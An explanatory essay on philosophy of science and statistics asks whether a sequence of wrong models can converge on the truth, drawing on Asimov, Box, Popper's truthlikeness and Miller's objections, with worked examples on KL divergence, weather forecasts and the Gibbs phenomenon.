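# Whether models that are always wrong can converge on the best description of a system

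## What it means for a model to be wrong and to converge

A scientific model is a description, a set of equations or a family of probability distributions that stands for some part of the world, called its target system. Examples include the picture of a gas as a box of billiard balls and the equations used in a weather forecast. No model matches its target system in every respect. Scientists still rank models, and they often talk as though repeated corrections were bringing them closer to the right description. Whether that makes sense when every model along the way is wrong depends a good deal on what "wrong" and "converge" mean.

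The shape of the Earth is the clearest example. In *The Relativity of Wrong* (1989), the science writer Isaac Asimov used it to answer a literature student who had written to him that people in every century thought they understood the universe and were later proved wrong, so modern knowledge must be wrong too. Asimov replied that the student had forgotten to ask how wrong. He compared theories of the Earth's shape by how far the surface would fall below a straight level line over one mile. On a flat Earth, the drop is 0. On a sphere 25,000 miles around, the size Eratosthenes calculated in antiquity, it is 0.000126 of a mile, or about 8 inches. Newton then argued that a spinning body must bulge at the equator, and surveyors confirmed this for the Earth in the eighteenth century. On this flattened sphere (an oblate spheroid), the drop varies from 7.973 to 8.027 inches by Asimov's figures.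 (On the modern reference spheroid, the north–south drop has a slightly wider range, about 7.97 to 8.05 inches, but this doesn't affect the argument.) In 1958 the satellite Vanguard I revealed that the bulge is slightly larger south of the equator than north of it. This makes the Earth slightly pear-shaped, but the correction was only millionths of an inch per mile.

The corrections shrank from 8 inches to a few hundredths of an inch to almost nothing. Asimov told the student that anyone who thinks the sphere is just as wrong as the plane holds a view "wronger than both of them put together".

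Geodesists are still refining their description of the Earth's shape. They now use the geoid, the surface that the oceans would take up under gravity and the Earth's rotation alone. *The Geoid* (SubbaRao, 2026) maps it for NASA from over a billion satellite observations. It rises at most 85 metres above the smooth spheroid, at Iceland, and dips at most 106 metres below it, off southern India. A sphere of the Earth's average radius is out by some 14 kilometres at the poles, so replacing the sphere with the spheroid cut the worst error more than a hundredfold. *我国科研人员发布目前精度最高的“地球重力图”* (Wang, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, describes a newer gravity model that resolves detail down to about 1.85 kilometres and, in rugged terrain, is up to 37 per cent more accurate than the earlier model its makers compared it with.

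This example is an easy case, though, because all these models describe a single measurable surface, and each is a special case of the next: a sphere is a spheroid with no flattening, and a plane is a sphere of unlimited radius. Asimov went on to claim that theories in general are "not so much wrong as incomplete", and he offered Copernicus as another case of refinement. But an Earth at rest is not a special case of an Earth in motion, so it is less clear what the small correction would be correcting. Even the flat Earth is nearly right only about curvature, where its error is 8 inches in a mile. A flat Earth must also either go on forever or have an edge, as Asimov pointed out, while the real Earth is finite and has no edge, and that error can't be measured in inches.

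### What Box meant

Statisticians have a version of the student's premise in the British statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful." According to Rick Wicklin's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (SAS, 2025), the first half appeared in a 1976 paper by Box, and the full sentence was first printed in 1979, in the proceedings of a 1978 conference.

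In 1976, Box criticized colleagues who kept adding terms to a model in the hope of making it correct. He argued that no amount of elaboration will make a model correct, so scientists should look for an economical description and worry about the errors that matter. He wrote that normal distributions and straight lines never occur in nature, but that a statistician who assumes both can often derive results that match the real world closely enough.

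Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, used the ideal gas law as an example. The law relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is a good approximation for many, and its form comes from a physical picture of how molecules behave. Box saw no need to ask whether such a law is true, since the answer is no if truth means the whole truth. He asked instead whether the model is illuminating and useful. He also explained why a model can be elaborated endlessly. Suppose a statistician assumes that errors follow the normal distribution. Extreme errors may be more common than that, so the statistician adds a parameter. The errors may also be lopsided, which takes another parameter. Then each error may depend on the one before it, or on the one before that. These changes concern only the errors, and the main equation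 and the choice of inputs could be questioned too.

Box recommended fitting a simple model, studying what it fails to explain, revising it and fitting it again, a cycle statisticians now call Box's loop. He remarked that model building offers only the pursuit of the perfect model, just as the Declaration of Independence promises only the pursuit of happiness. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) presents the loop as a way to build successively better models, but warns that the fitting and testing of complex models are themselves approximate, so scientists may reject a sound model by mistake and go in the wrong direction.

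Some critics find Box's aphorism close to empty, and *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) would replace "less wrong" with "slightly more right". A more immediate problem with Box's use of "wrong" is that a model can leave out part of the truth without containing anything false.

### Leaving out and misstating

A model of the solar system may give only the position of each planet over time. It leaves out what the planets consist of, but that does not make it wrong about their composition. A model of a skater on frictionless ice is wrong about the ice, which has some friction, and the modeller knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls the first practice Aristotelian idealisation, or abstraction, and the second Galilean idealisation, after Galileo's habit of simplifying whatever was too hard to treat in full. *Idealization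 and abstraction* (2018) makes much the same distinction, between omitting detail and deliberately describing the world inaccurately, and uses "idealisation" only for the second. In this narrower and clearer usage, an idealisation is an assumption that the modeller makes on purpose, knowing it to be false.

The line between omitting something and misrepresenting it is not always sharp. An equation of motion with no friction term could leave friction unspecified or set it to zero, and it would look the same either way. Some philosophers count leaving out a cause that matters as abstraction, even though the result is false. Many models both omit and misrepresent, as the planetary model does when it treats the planets as perfect spheres. Some false assumptions are simply mistakes. In Asimov's telling, the Sumerians believed that the Earth was flat. A surveyor mapping a town today also treats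 the Earth as flat, but knows that it isn't and that the error doesn't matter for the map.

The distinction matters because modellers correct gaps and falsehoods differently. They can fill a gap and keep everything already in the model, but they have to remove a falsehood, and they hope to do it gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a condition under which this works. As a real system gets closer to the ideal one, its behaviour must get closer to the ideal behaviour. Ice meets this condition as it gets smoother, so results about frictionless ice are roughly true of a good rink. Other idealisations fail it. In statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, a perfectly sharp transition such as boiling appears only when the theorist assumes infinitely many particles. Any finite number, however large, gives a slightly smooth change, so the infinite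 system does something that no finite system does. *Deidealization* disputes the more general assumption that scientists can reverse idealisation by removing the false parts one at a time. Models are far less flexible than that, and removing an idealisation often takes creative work of its own.

### Four things that "converge" can mean

Scientists use the word for at least four different events, and a surveyor can illustrate most of them.

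The fitted values of a wrong model can converge. If the surveyor assumes that the Earth is a sphere and estimates its radius from measurements spread evenly over the globe, the estimate will vary less as measurements are added and settle near 6,371 kilometres. The Earth has no single radius, so this is the best value of a quantity that, strictly, does not exist. More data of the same kind will make the estimate steadier but won't change the model from a sphere to a spheroid.

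Successive models can approach the system, as Asimov described, each replacing the last and coming closer to the real shape.

A forecaster's predictions can get arbitrarily close to the best possible ones without a correct account of the system. Asimov noted that the Earth-centred theory of the planets lasted as long as it did because its results were fairly good by the measurement standards of the time. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder went further in Scientific American's *The Truth about Scientific Models*, arguing that correct predictions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good model. In her view, a good model explains a lot of data with few assumptions.

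Finally, different models can come to agree. Agreement is reassuring when the models rest on different false assumptions, because the result is then harder to attribute to any one assumption, but much less so when they share a false assumption. Two surveyors who both assume the Earth is a sphere and both work near Paris will agree more and more closely on its radius, but their agreement is no evidence about the poles. A colleague in Lapland would get a larger figure, and they would learn more from that disagreement because it is evidence that the Earth is not a sphere.

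People can check whether estimates have settled, or whether models agree, by comparing the outputs, without knowing the truth. But they need a measure of closeness to tell whether models are approaching the system or whether predictions are improving without limit. The choice of measure can change the verdict, as the flat Earth example showed. The philosopher Karl Popper tried to supply a measure for theories in general with his idea of truthlikeness, the closeness of a theory to the whole truth. For models that give probabilities, statisticians have a standard measure, which can be explained using a coin.

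### Two wrong models of a fair coin

Suppose a gambler considers two models of a fair coin, one that gives heads a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.9. Both are wrong, so together they form what statisticians call a misspecified family, a set of distributions that does not contain the one that generates the data. Box's remark is easiest to defend when it refers to families. As *Are all models wrong?* (2025) reads him, a "model" is a whole class, such as all straight-line relationships, and any class that a scientist can use in practice will be wrong about how the data arise.

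To score a model on a single flip, take the probability that it gave to the side that came up, take the logarithm, and change the sign. This is the log-loss, and lower is better. A confident model loses little when it is right and a great deal when it is wrong. With natural logarithms the losses are:

| Probability given to heads | Loss if heads | Loss if tails | Average loss on a fair coin | Excess over the true model |
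|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.714 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 1.204 | 0.511 |

The last column, which comes from the unrounded averages, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average extra log-loss per observation from predicting with a given distribution instead of the true one. If P is the true distribution and Q the model's, the formula is

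D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. For the 0.6 model it gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), which is −0.0912 + 0.1116, or 0.0204. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. So both of the gambler's models are wrong, and the 0.6 model is less wrong, by a factor of about 25. Even the true model loses 0.693 per flip, because nobody can foresee a fair coin. Predictions that "improve without limit" close in on that floor and do not go through it.

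The gambler can learn from the flips by using Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the two models. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose the gambler starts with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.1, or four. After ten flips with five heads, the odds are about 135 to 1 in favour of the 0.6 model. After a hundred flips, again evenly split, they are about 2 × 10²¹ to 1. The gambler is now almost certain of a false model, despite making no mistake in the arithmetic, because a posterior only compares the models on the list and the fair coin was not on it. If the fair coin had been listed with the same starting probability, those hundred flips would have favoured it over the 0.6 model by less than 8 to 1, because the 0.6 model's error is only 0.020 per flip. A thousand evenly split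 flips would have put the odds above 700 million to 1.

Adding more wrong candidates does not always help. If the gambler allows every probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the best-fitting value settles at 0.6.

Replacing the model may help, depending on what the replacements converge to. One sequence of models might give heads a probability of 0.9, then 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and so on, halving the distance to 0.5 each time. Every model is wrong, but the divergence falls from 0.511 to 0.087, 0.020 and 0.005, getting arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. Another sequence might give heads 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.725 and so on, halving the distance to 0.7 each time. Each model is again less wrong than the one before, and the sequence also converges, but its divergence never falls below 0.087.

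## Logical definitions of closeness to the truth

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth by convergence. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he described scientists measuring the speed of light in different ways, using transits of Venus, eclipses of Jupiter's moons, or the methods of the French physicists Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but as each scientist perfects the method, the results "move steadily together toward a destined centre". Peirce believed that all research works like this, and by "the truth" he meant the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to reach. He conceded that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, but thought it would not change the opinion people would reach if they carried inquiry far enough.

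In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine raised several objections to this definition. It assumes a final version of scientific method and an endless process of applying it. It also assumes that one theory would come out best, but Quine thought it more likely that countless theories would tie for first place. Finally, it treats the truth as the limit of a series of theories, the way zero is the limit of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Quine pointed out that a limit depends on the notion of "nearer than", which is defined for numbers but not for theories.

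The gap is hard to see in Peirce's example, because the speed of light is a number, and in Asimov's, because he compared shapes of the Earth in inches. The objection can be answered in some cases. Mathematicians can measure how far apart two curves are, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence was enough to rank the gambler's two models of a coin. But many theories are not numbers, curves or probabilities. Copernicus's theory is partly about which bodies go round which, and anyone who thinks it is nearer to the truth than the Earth-centred theory it replaced needs to say what "nearer" means for that kind of claim.

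### Popper's definition and why it fails

Popper needed a definition of closeness to the truth more than most philosophers did, because he held that scientific theories are bold guesses, probably all false, and that science still makes progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that someone who believes that science aims at truth, that it progresses, and that its theories are false can be consistent only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others.

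Popper's 1963 definition of closeness to the truth uses only logic. It divides everything that follows from a theory into true and false consequences. Even a false theory has some true consequences. For example, the false claim that there are nine planets implies the true claim that there are more than five. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences, B has all of A's false ones, and the two theories are not equivalent.

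In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can do either. According to *Popper on Truthlikeness* (Oddie 1986), Carl Hempel had proved a slightly narrower result in 1970 but did not publish it. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) gives the short proof in two halves, one for gaining truths and one for shedding falsehoods.

The theory that there are nine planets is false. Adding the truth that Jupiter is the largest planet gives the theory a new true consequence, but also a new false one, "there are nine planets and Jupiter is the largest". This did not follow before, because the old theory did not entail that Jupiter is the largest. The same happens whenever a theory with a false consequence f gains a true consequence t. The theory also gains "t and f", which is false because f is. The old theory can't already have entailed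 "t and f", or it would have entailed t.

Removing a falsehood doesn't help either if the theory keeps another one, because the theory also loses a truth. For example, a theory might say that there are nine planets and that Saturn is the largest. Without the claim about Saturn, the theory no longer implies the falsehood "Saturn is the largest", but it also no longer implies "if there are nine planets, Saturn is the largest". That conditional is true, because logicians count a conditional as true whenever its first part is false. In general, a theory that keeps a falsehood f and loses a falsehood g must also lose the truth "if f then g", because f and that conditional together imply g.

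So, on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. The definition therefore cannot rank Newton's physics above Aristotle's, since both are false. Nor is any false theory as close to the truth as a tautology, a statement such as "either it is raining or it isn't", which has no false consequences because it rules nothing out.

Ignoring the false consequences and comparing only the true ones does not repair the definition, because any addition to a false theory then counts as an improvement. By this standard, the theory that there are nine planets, all made of green cheese, is closer to the truth than the theory that there are nine planets.

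Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls Popper's reaction to the theorem disappointing, since he merely replied that nobody needed a precise definition. Popper still held this view in 1982, when he admitted that his own definition had failed but wrote that "a formal definition of verisimilitude is not needed for talking sensibly about it". Johansson (2016) quotes this passage in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* and sides with Popper. Johansson argues that travellers must have been able to tell that one country was richer or more corrupt than another before economists had an index for either, or nobody could now discuss which index is best. Truthlikeness may likewise have a workable informal meaning but no index yet.

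Informal judgement seems to be enough in easy cases, such as judging that a bus timetable that is ten minutes out is closer to the truth than one that is half an hour out. But it is a poor guide when two theories get different things wrong. Popper's definition looked like common sense for a decade before it turned out to rank none of the theories he wanted to rank.

### Restricting the consequences that count

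Most later work uses a toy world that Tichý introduced in 1974. In it, the weather is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, which makes eight possible kinds of weather. Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake, "cold, dry and windy" makes two, and "cold, dry and still" makes three. Almost everyone would rank them in that order.

Popper's method can't produce this order. If we count rewordings of the same statement as one, each of the three forecasts has 128 consequences in this small language, 64 true and 64 false. So does every other complete forecast that is wrong about anything.

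One response is to keep Popper's idea but count only some consequences. Penalising a forecaster for "if it is hot, it is dry" as well as for "dry" looks like double counting, and Tichý and Miller's proof relies on compound consequences of this kind. Counting only the basic traits would be too strict, because "hot or rainy" entails neither "hot" nor "rainy" and so would score no better than saying nothing. In 2010 Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner proposed counting basic traits, their negations, and "or" statements built from these. Their rule correctly ranks "hot but dry" above "dry", and "dry" above "cold and dry".

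The relevant-consequence approach still never places a falsehood closer to the truth than a tautology. Schurz and Weingartner can fix this by giving each consequence a numerical weight and summing the weights, but only when a theory has finitely many relevant consequences. Philosophers also have not finished extending the approach from toy languages to languages that can express real scientific theories.

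### Counting mistakes

Tichý and, separately, Risto Hilpinen stopped defining closeness to the truth by a theory's consequences and returned to the idea of likeness. In the weather example, the distance between two complete descriptions is the number of traits on which they differ, so a complete forecast can be scored by counting its mistakes. A forecast such as "hot" leaves rain and wind open, so it allows four of the eight possibilities, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 mistakes. Giving it a single score requires a rule for combining those numbers.

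The simplest way is to average the numbers, as Tichý and later Graham Oddie did. Ilkka Niiniluoto preferred to combine the smallest number, which measures how close a statement comes to being true, with the sum of all the numbers, which grows as a statement becomes vaguer. The table gives both scores, and Niiniluoto's uses the Stanford Encyclopedia's equal weighting of the two parts. A lower score means a statement is closer to the truth.

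| Forecast | True? | Mistakes in each possibility it allows | Average | Half of (smallest + sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hot | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hot or rainy, or both | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.17 | 3.5 |
| Any weather at all | Yes | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
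| Cold | No | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Cold and dry | No | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(The encyclopedia prints averages of 1.3 for "hot" and 1.7 for "cold", but the distances average 1 and 2.)

On either measure, the false forecast "hot, rainy and still" scores better than the true forecast "hot or rainy, or both". Popper wanted this result but couldn't get it. A detailed description with one mistake can be closer to the whole truth than a vague description with none. Box's gas law could therefore be closer to the truth about gases than any number of vague but true statements about them.

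### The dispute over averages

The two measures disagree further down the table, and each gives some answers that are hard to accept.

Averaging can give a forecaster a worse score after she learns something true. Suppose she knows only that it is hot, dry or windy, which is true and rules out one possibility, cold, rainy and still. The average number of mistakes across the remaining possibilities is 1.43. She then learns, correctly, that it is not cold, rainy and windy either, which leaves "hot or dry". The average rises to 1.5, the same as if she had no information, because the possibility she ruled out contained only one mistake, which was below the average. Popper and Miller take it as a principle that the more informative of two true statements is closer to the truth, and averaging violates this principle.

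Niiniluoto's measure satisfies the principle, but adding a mistake to a forecast can improve its score. "Cold" scores 4.5, "cold and dry" 3.5, and "cold, dry and still" 3, where lower scores are better. Each forecast adds an error to the one before, but the gain from being more definite outweighs the penalty for the error.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument against Popper's principle that the more informative of two true statements is closer to the truth. The argument uses the number of planets, which is eight. Among the falsehoods "between 10 and 20", "between 11 and 20" and so on up to "exactly 20", each is more informative than the last and further from the truth. Adding "or exactly 8" to each one makes them all true. According to the argument, it would be odd if this small change reversed the order, so that "8 or 20" became the closest to the truth. But Popper's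 principle ranks it closest, because it is the most informative.

This weakens the principle but does little to support averaging. The average distance of "8, or between 10 and 20" is 6.4. It rises to 8.4 for "8, or between 17 and 20", as the argument requires, but then falls to 6 for "8 or 20", making that the best of the three by this measure.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about method. Tichý trusted judgements about particular cases, Popper and Miller trusted general principles, and Niiniluoto adjusts each to fit the other. Schurz and Weingartner doubt that there is any objective way to choose. One cannot simply combine the best of every approach either. In *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, Oddie (2013) proved that combining a strong form of the likeness approach with the requirements of either the content or the consequence approach makes truthlikeness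 trivial in the same way that Popper's definition did.

However, the measures differ only on statements that leave something open. For a complete description, the average and Niiniluoto's score both equal the number of mistakes, and a model that gives a definite value to every quantity it covers is complete in that sense. All of the measures need an agreed way to count mistakes, and Miller attacked that.

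### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

Miller asks us to imagine people who share our word "hot" but use "minnesotan" and "arizonan" instead of "rainy" and "windy". Weather is minnesotan if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and arizonan if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. These people can describe all eight kinds of weather, so every forecast in our language has a translation in theirs.

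| | Our words | Mistakes | Their words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Forecast A | Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Forecast B | Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Forecast C | Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Translation has reversed the ranking, so A, which was the best of the three forecasts, is now the worst. Yet the weather is the same, and all three forecasts are false in both languages. Closeness to the truth, counted this way, therefore depends on the language the forecasts are stated in, even though whether they are true does not.

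Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. If we object that "minnesotan" is a compound, a speaker of the other language can say the same of "rainy", which they can define as "hot if and only if minnesotan". Miller made a similar argument about numerical predictions, where the choice of basic quantities can determine which of two theories has the smaller error.

Many philosophers reply that the solution has to come from outside logic. They say that heat, rain and wind are real features of the world, while being minnesotan artificially groups unlike things. In *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, Britton defends a solution of this type and argues that Miller's problem can't be solved without taking a metaphysical position on when properties are identical.

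The reply makes closeness to the truth objective again, but harder to know. Suppose you have learned only that it is raining. If rain is one of the real features, you can be sure that forecast A is closer to the truth than forecast B, since they differ only about rain. If being minnesotan is the real feature, you can't be sure, because B is right about it on a hot day and A is right about it on a cold day. So you would need evidence about which features are real, as well as about the weather.

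Such evidence may exist, because a property that has causes and effects in its own right has a better claim to be real than one that doesn't. Rain fills a gauge whether the day is hot or cold, but nothing we know of responds to minnesotan weather as such. This is hardly controversial for the weather, but the case is less clear in physics. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as the basic quantities, or with mass and momentum, and neither choice seems artificial.

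Tichý gave Miller a different answer in 1978, denying that the two languages can be translated into each other. On this view, a possibility is a point in a space, and its identity depends partly on which points are its neighbours. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours because they are one change apart. Their supposed translations, "hot, minnesotan, arizonan" and "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan", are three changes apart. Possibilities with different neighbours are different possibilities, so the two sets of forecasts never expressed the same propositions and no ranking was reversed.

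The argument is valid, but it leaves two groups of forecasters looking at the same sky, one close to the truth and the other far from it, with no common measure between them. Jiří Raclavský accepts something like this. He rejects Miller's demand that a ranking survive translation in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, and computes closeness to the truth relative to a system of concepts in *Verisimilitude Vindicated*. This relative measure is enough to explain progress among scientists who share their basic concepts. It helps least when a new theory replaces those concepts, as relativity did with mass and velocity, which is when people most want to know whether science got closer to the truth.

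### Estimating closeness when the truth is unknown

All these calculations started from the true weather. Critics of truthlikeness object that we can't apply a measure of closeness to the truth unless we can find out the truth, in which case we don't need the measure.

Collecting truths one at a time does not guarantee progress toward the whole truth, because adding a truth to a false belief can make the belief less accurate. Suppose you believe that there are either 7 planets or 100, when there are actually 8. You then learn, correctly, that there are more than 7, and validly conclude that there are 100. The average error of your belief has risen from 46.5 planets to 92.

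Niiniluoto's way out, from 1977, is to estimate closeness as one estimates any other quantity that one can't observe. List the possible truths C₁, C₂ and so on. Work out how close a statement A would be to the truth if each of them held, and average the results, weighting each by its probability given the evidence e:

expected truthlikeness of A = Σ TL(A | Cᵢ) P(Cᵢ | e).

Here TL(A | Cᵢ) is the truthlikeness that A would have if Cᵢ were the truth.

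A forecast can have the highest expected truthlikeness, and so be your best estimate of the whole truth, even when its probability is zero. Suppose a reliable source tells you that exactly two of the three traits hot, rainy and windy hold today, and you have no idea which two. The forecast "hot, rainy and windy" is then certain to contain exactly one mistake. If you pick two traits and deny the other, as in "hot, rainy and still", you have a one-in-three chance of being exactly right and a two-in-three chance of making two mistakes, which gives an expected error of 1.33. The statement that exactly two traits hold, which you know to be true, also has an average error of 1.33.

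This answers the dilemma only to the extent that the probabilities are reliable. The formula needs a complete list of possible truths. The gambler with two wrong models of a coin had no such list, and after becoming almost certain of the 0.6 model would also estimate that it was almost perfectly close to the truth. Learning theorists call the missing assumption realizability, which means that the true process is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Jeffrey Barrett avoids listing possible truths by judging old theories by their successors, but this requires trusting the successors.

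Another difficulty arises when people hold probabilities instead of a single belief. It seems that a good score should reward probability placed near the truth, so that someone who is wrong but leans towards 9 planets does better than someone who leans towards 9 billion. It also seems that nobody should expect to improve their score by switching to probabilities they don't believe. Oddie argued in 2019 that, on weak assumptions, no score can meet both requirements, though Miriam Schoenfield has disputed how much follows from this. Log-loss meets the second requirement but not the first, because two forecasters who each gave the true number a probability of 0.1 lose the same amount wherever they put the other 0.9.

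### A 2026 theory of partial truth

In *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, the astrophysicist Gustavo Romero (2026) proposes a more modest measure. He scores a theory's separate testable claims against measurements and averages the scores, rather than trying to find the theory's distance from the whole truth.

A claim about a quantity scores 1 minus the size of its error divided by a chosen scale, with a minimum of 0. If a model puts an electrical resistance at 90 ohms, the measured value is 100 ohms, and the scale is 100 ohms, the claim scores 0.9. The score of a compound description is the mean of its claims' scores, weighted by each claim's relevance to the question.

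Romero designed the averaging to meet an objection to earlier theories of this kind, including some of his own. In those theories, the score of "p and q" is halfway between the scores of p and q, and the same rule is applied repeatedly for longer statements. Gracia Di Rienzo pointed out in 2025 that the result depends on where the brackets go. If p, q and r score 1, 0.5 and 0, "(p and q) and r" scores 0.375 and "p and (q and r)" scores 0.625, though the two statements mean the same thing. Romero averages the scores of all three basic claims at once, which gives 0.5 for both statements.

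The relevance weights prevent a theory from raising its score by adding irrelevant truths. Suppose a laboratory report predicts a resistance of 10 ohms where the measured value is 100, which scores 0.1, and also gives nine exact measurements of marks on the specimen holder. A plain average would be 0.91. If the marks have no relevance to the question, their weight is zero and the score stays at 0.1. Nor can a false theory be improved by adding a falsehood that scores 0, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, because a relevant falsehood lowers the average and an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged. Tichý and Miller's proof does not apply here either, because "t and f" is not an extra basic claim once t and f are on the list.

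Miller's objection still applies, because Romero requires everyone to fix the list of basic claims before comparing anything and admits that a different list can give a different score. In his example, a model that puts two resistances at 90 and 240 ohms, where the measured values are 100 and 200, scores 0.85. Replacing "exactly 240" with the two claims "at least 240" and "at most 240", which together mean the same, raises the score to 0.9. The weather forecasts' scores also depend on the wording. If true traits score 1 and false ones 0, "cold, rainy, windy" scores two thirds in our words and zero in Miller's.

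The choice of scale can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose a rival model puts the resistances at 98 and 250 ohms. Dividing each error by the measured value gives the rival a score of 0.865 and the first model 0.85. Dividing instead by the width of each component's operating range, 200 ohms for both, gives the rival 0.87 and the first model 0.875. Romero advises justifying the scale beforehand and reporting when a ranking depends on it.

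Because the scores come from measurements, anyone can calculate them without knowing the truth, but they are only as accurate as the measurements. Romero's astronomical example is the rate at which the star ζ Puppis loses mass. A claim of 4.0 millionths of a solar mass per year scores 0.857 against a published estimate of 3.5, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. With the scale kept at 3.5, the claim should score 1 if the real rate is 4.0, but only about 0.36 if the real rate is half the estimate.

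## Measuring the error of a quantitative model

Quine objected that "nearer than" makes sense for numbers but not for theories. This objection doesn't apply to a single numerical prediction, but most quantitative models make many, one for each place, time or quantity they cover. Ranking two models therefore requires deciding which numbers to compare and how to combine the errors. Different choices can reverse the ranking, even when we know the truth exactly.

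### Where to look

Suppose the true relationship between two quantities is y = x², and a modeller approximates it with a straight line. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest average squared vertical distance from the curve. The curve gets steeper as x grows, so the best line depends on the range of x. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, it is y = 2x − 2/3.

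| Line | Mean squared error, 0 to 1 | Mean squared error, 0 to 2 | Prediction at x = 2 (truth: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x − 1/6 | 0.006 | 0.672 | 1.83 |
| y = 2x − 2/3 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 3.33 |

The shallow line is sixteen times better on the short range and more than seven times worse on the long one. A modeller who only collects data between 0 and 1 can estimate the shallow line to any number of decimal places, and it will still predict 1.83 at x = 2.

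Between 0 and 1, the curve lies above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. A modeller using Box's loop of fitting and checking might notice this pattern and see that the line is wrong. But the pattern isn't enough to predict the curve's value at 2, because many curves that look like x² up to 1 diverge from it afterwards.

### How to combine the errors

Averaging the squared errors is also a choice. Between 0 and 1, the least-squares line is off by as much as 1/6. The line y = x − 1/8 is never off by more than 1/8, so it is better for someone who cares about the worst case, although its mean squared error is about 31 per cent higher.

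The two standards nearly agree about straight lines, but they can disagree completely about a sequence of models. Take a square wave, a signal that switches back and forth between −1 and 1. Engineers often approximate it by adding up smooth sine waves:

(4/π)(sin t + (sin 3t)/3 + (sin 5t)/5 + …).

Stopping the Fourier series of a square wave after any number of terms gives the smallest mean squared error possible with those sine waves. Each sum also overshoots the square wave's maximum of 1 after an upward jump before it settles down.

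| Sine waves added | Mean squared error | Highest value (truth: 1) | Overshoot as a share of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 1.273 | 13.7% |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1.180 | 9.0% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 1.179 | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 1.179 | 8.9% |

The mean squared error goes to zero, but the overshoot never falls below about 9 per cent of the jump. Mathematicians call this the Gibbs phenomenon. As the engineer adds waves, the overshoot gets narrower and moves closer to the jump, so it adds less and less to the mean squared error. At any fixed moment between jumps, the sum approaches the right value, because the overshoot eventually moves past that moment.

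Whether the overshoot matters depends on what the engineer wants to know. If the signal is in volts and a component burns out above 1.1 volts, an engineer using any sum in the sequence would wrongly predict that the component will burn out. The engineer can remove the overshoot by averaging the successive sums, but this increases the mean squared error.

### Which quantities to compare

Miller (1975) showed in *The accuracy of predictions* that a ranking of models by error can also depend on which of several equivalent quantities we compare. This is the numerical counterpart of his objection to counting mistakes in weather forecasts, but it doesn't rely on invented words such as "minnesotan" and "arizonan".

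A cart rolls along a track at constant speed. Theories A and B each predict its starting position x, in metres, and its speed y, in metres per second. These two values determine where each theory predicts the cart will be later.

| Quantity | Error of A | Error of B | Closer theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position, x | 1 | 2 | A |
| Speed, y | 1 | −1.2 | A |
| Position after 1 second, x + y | 2 | 0.8 | B |
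| Position after 2 seconds, x + 2y | 3 | −0.4 | B |

A is closer on starting position and speed, and B is closer on both later positions. Yet either pair of quantities determines the other. B does well later because its starting position for the cart is too far forward and its speed is too low, so the two errors partly cancel. B's predicted position is closer from about half a second until 15 seconds, and A's is closer before and after that.

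Someone could construct a reversal like this for almost any two such theories. The exception is when one theory's errors are a fixed multiple of the other's. If B had been out by 2 on both starting position and speed, it would have been twice as far out as A at every later time.

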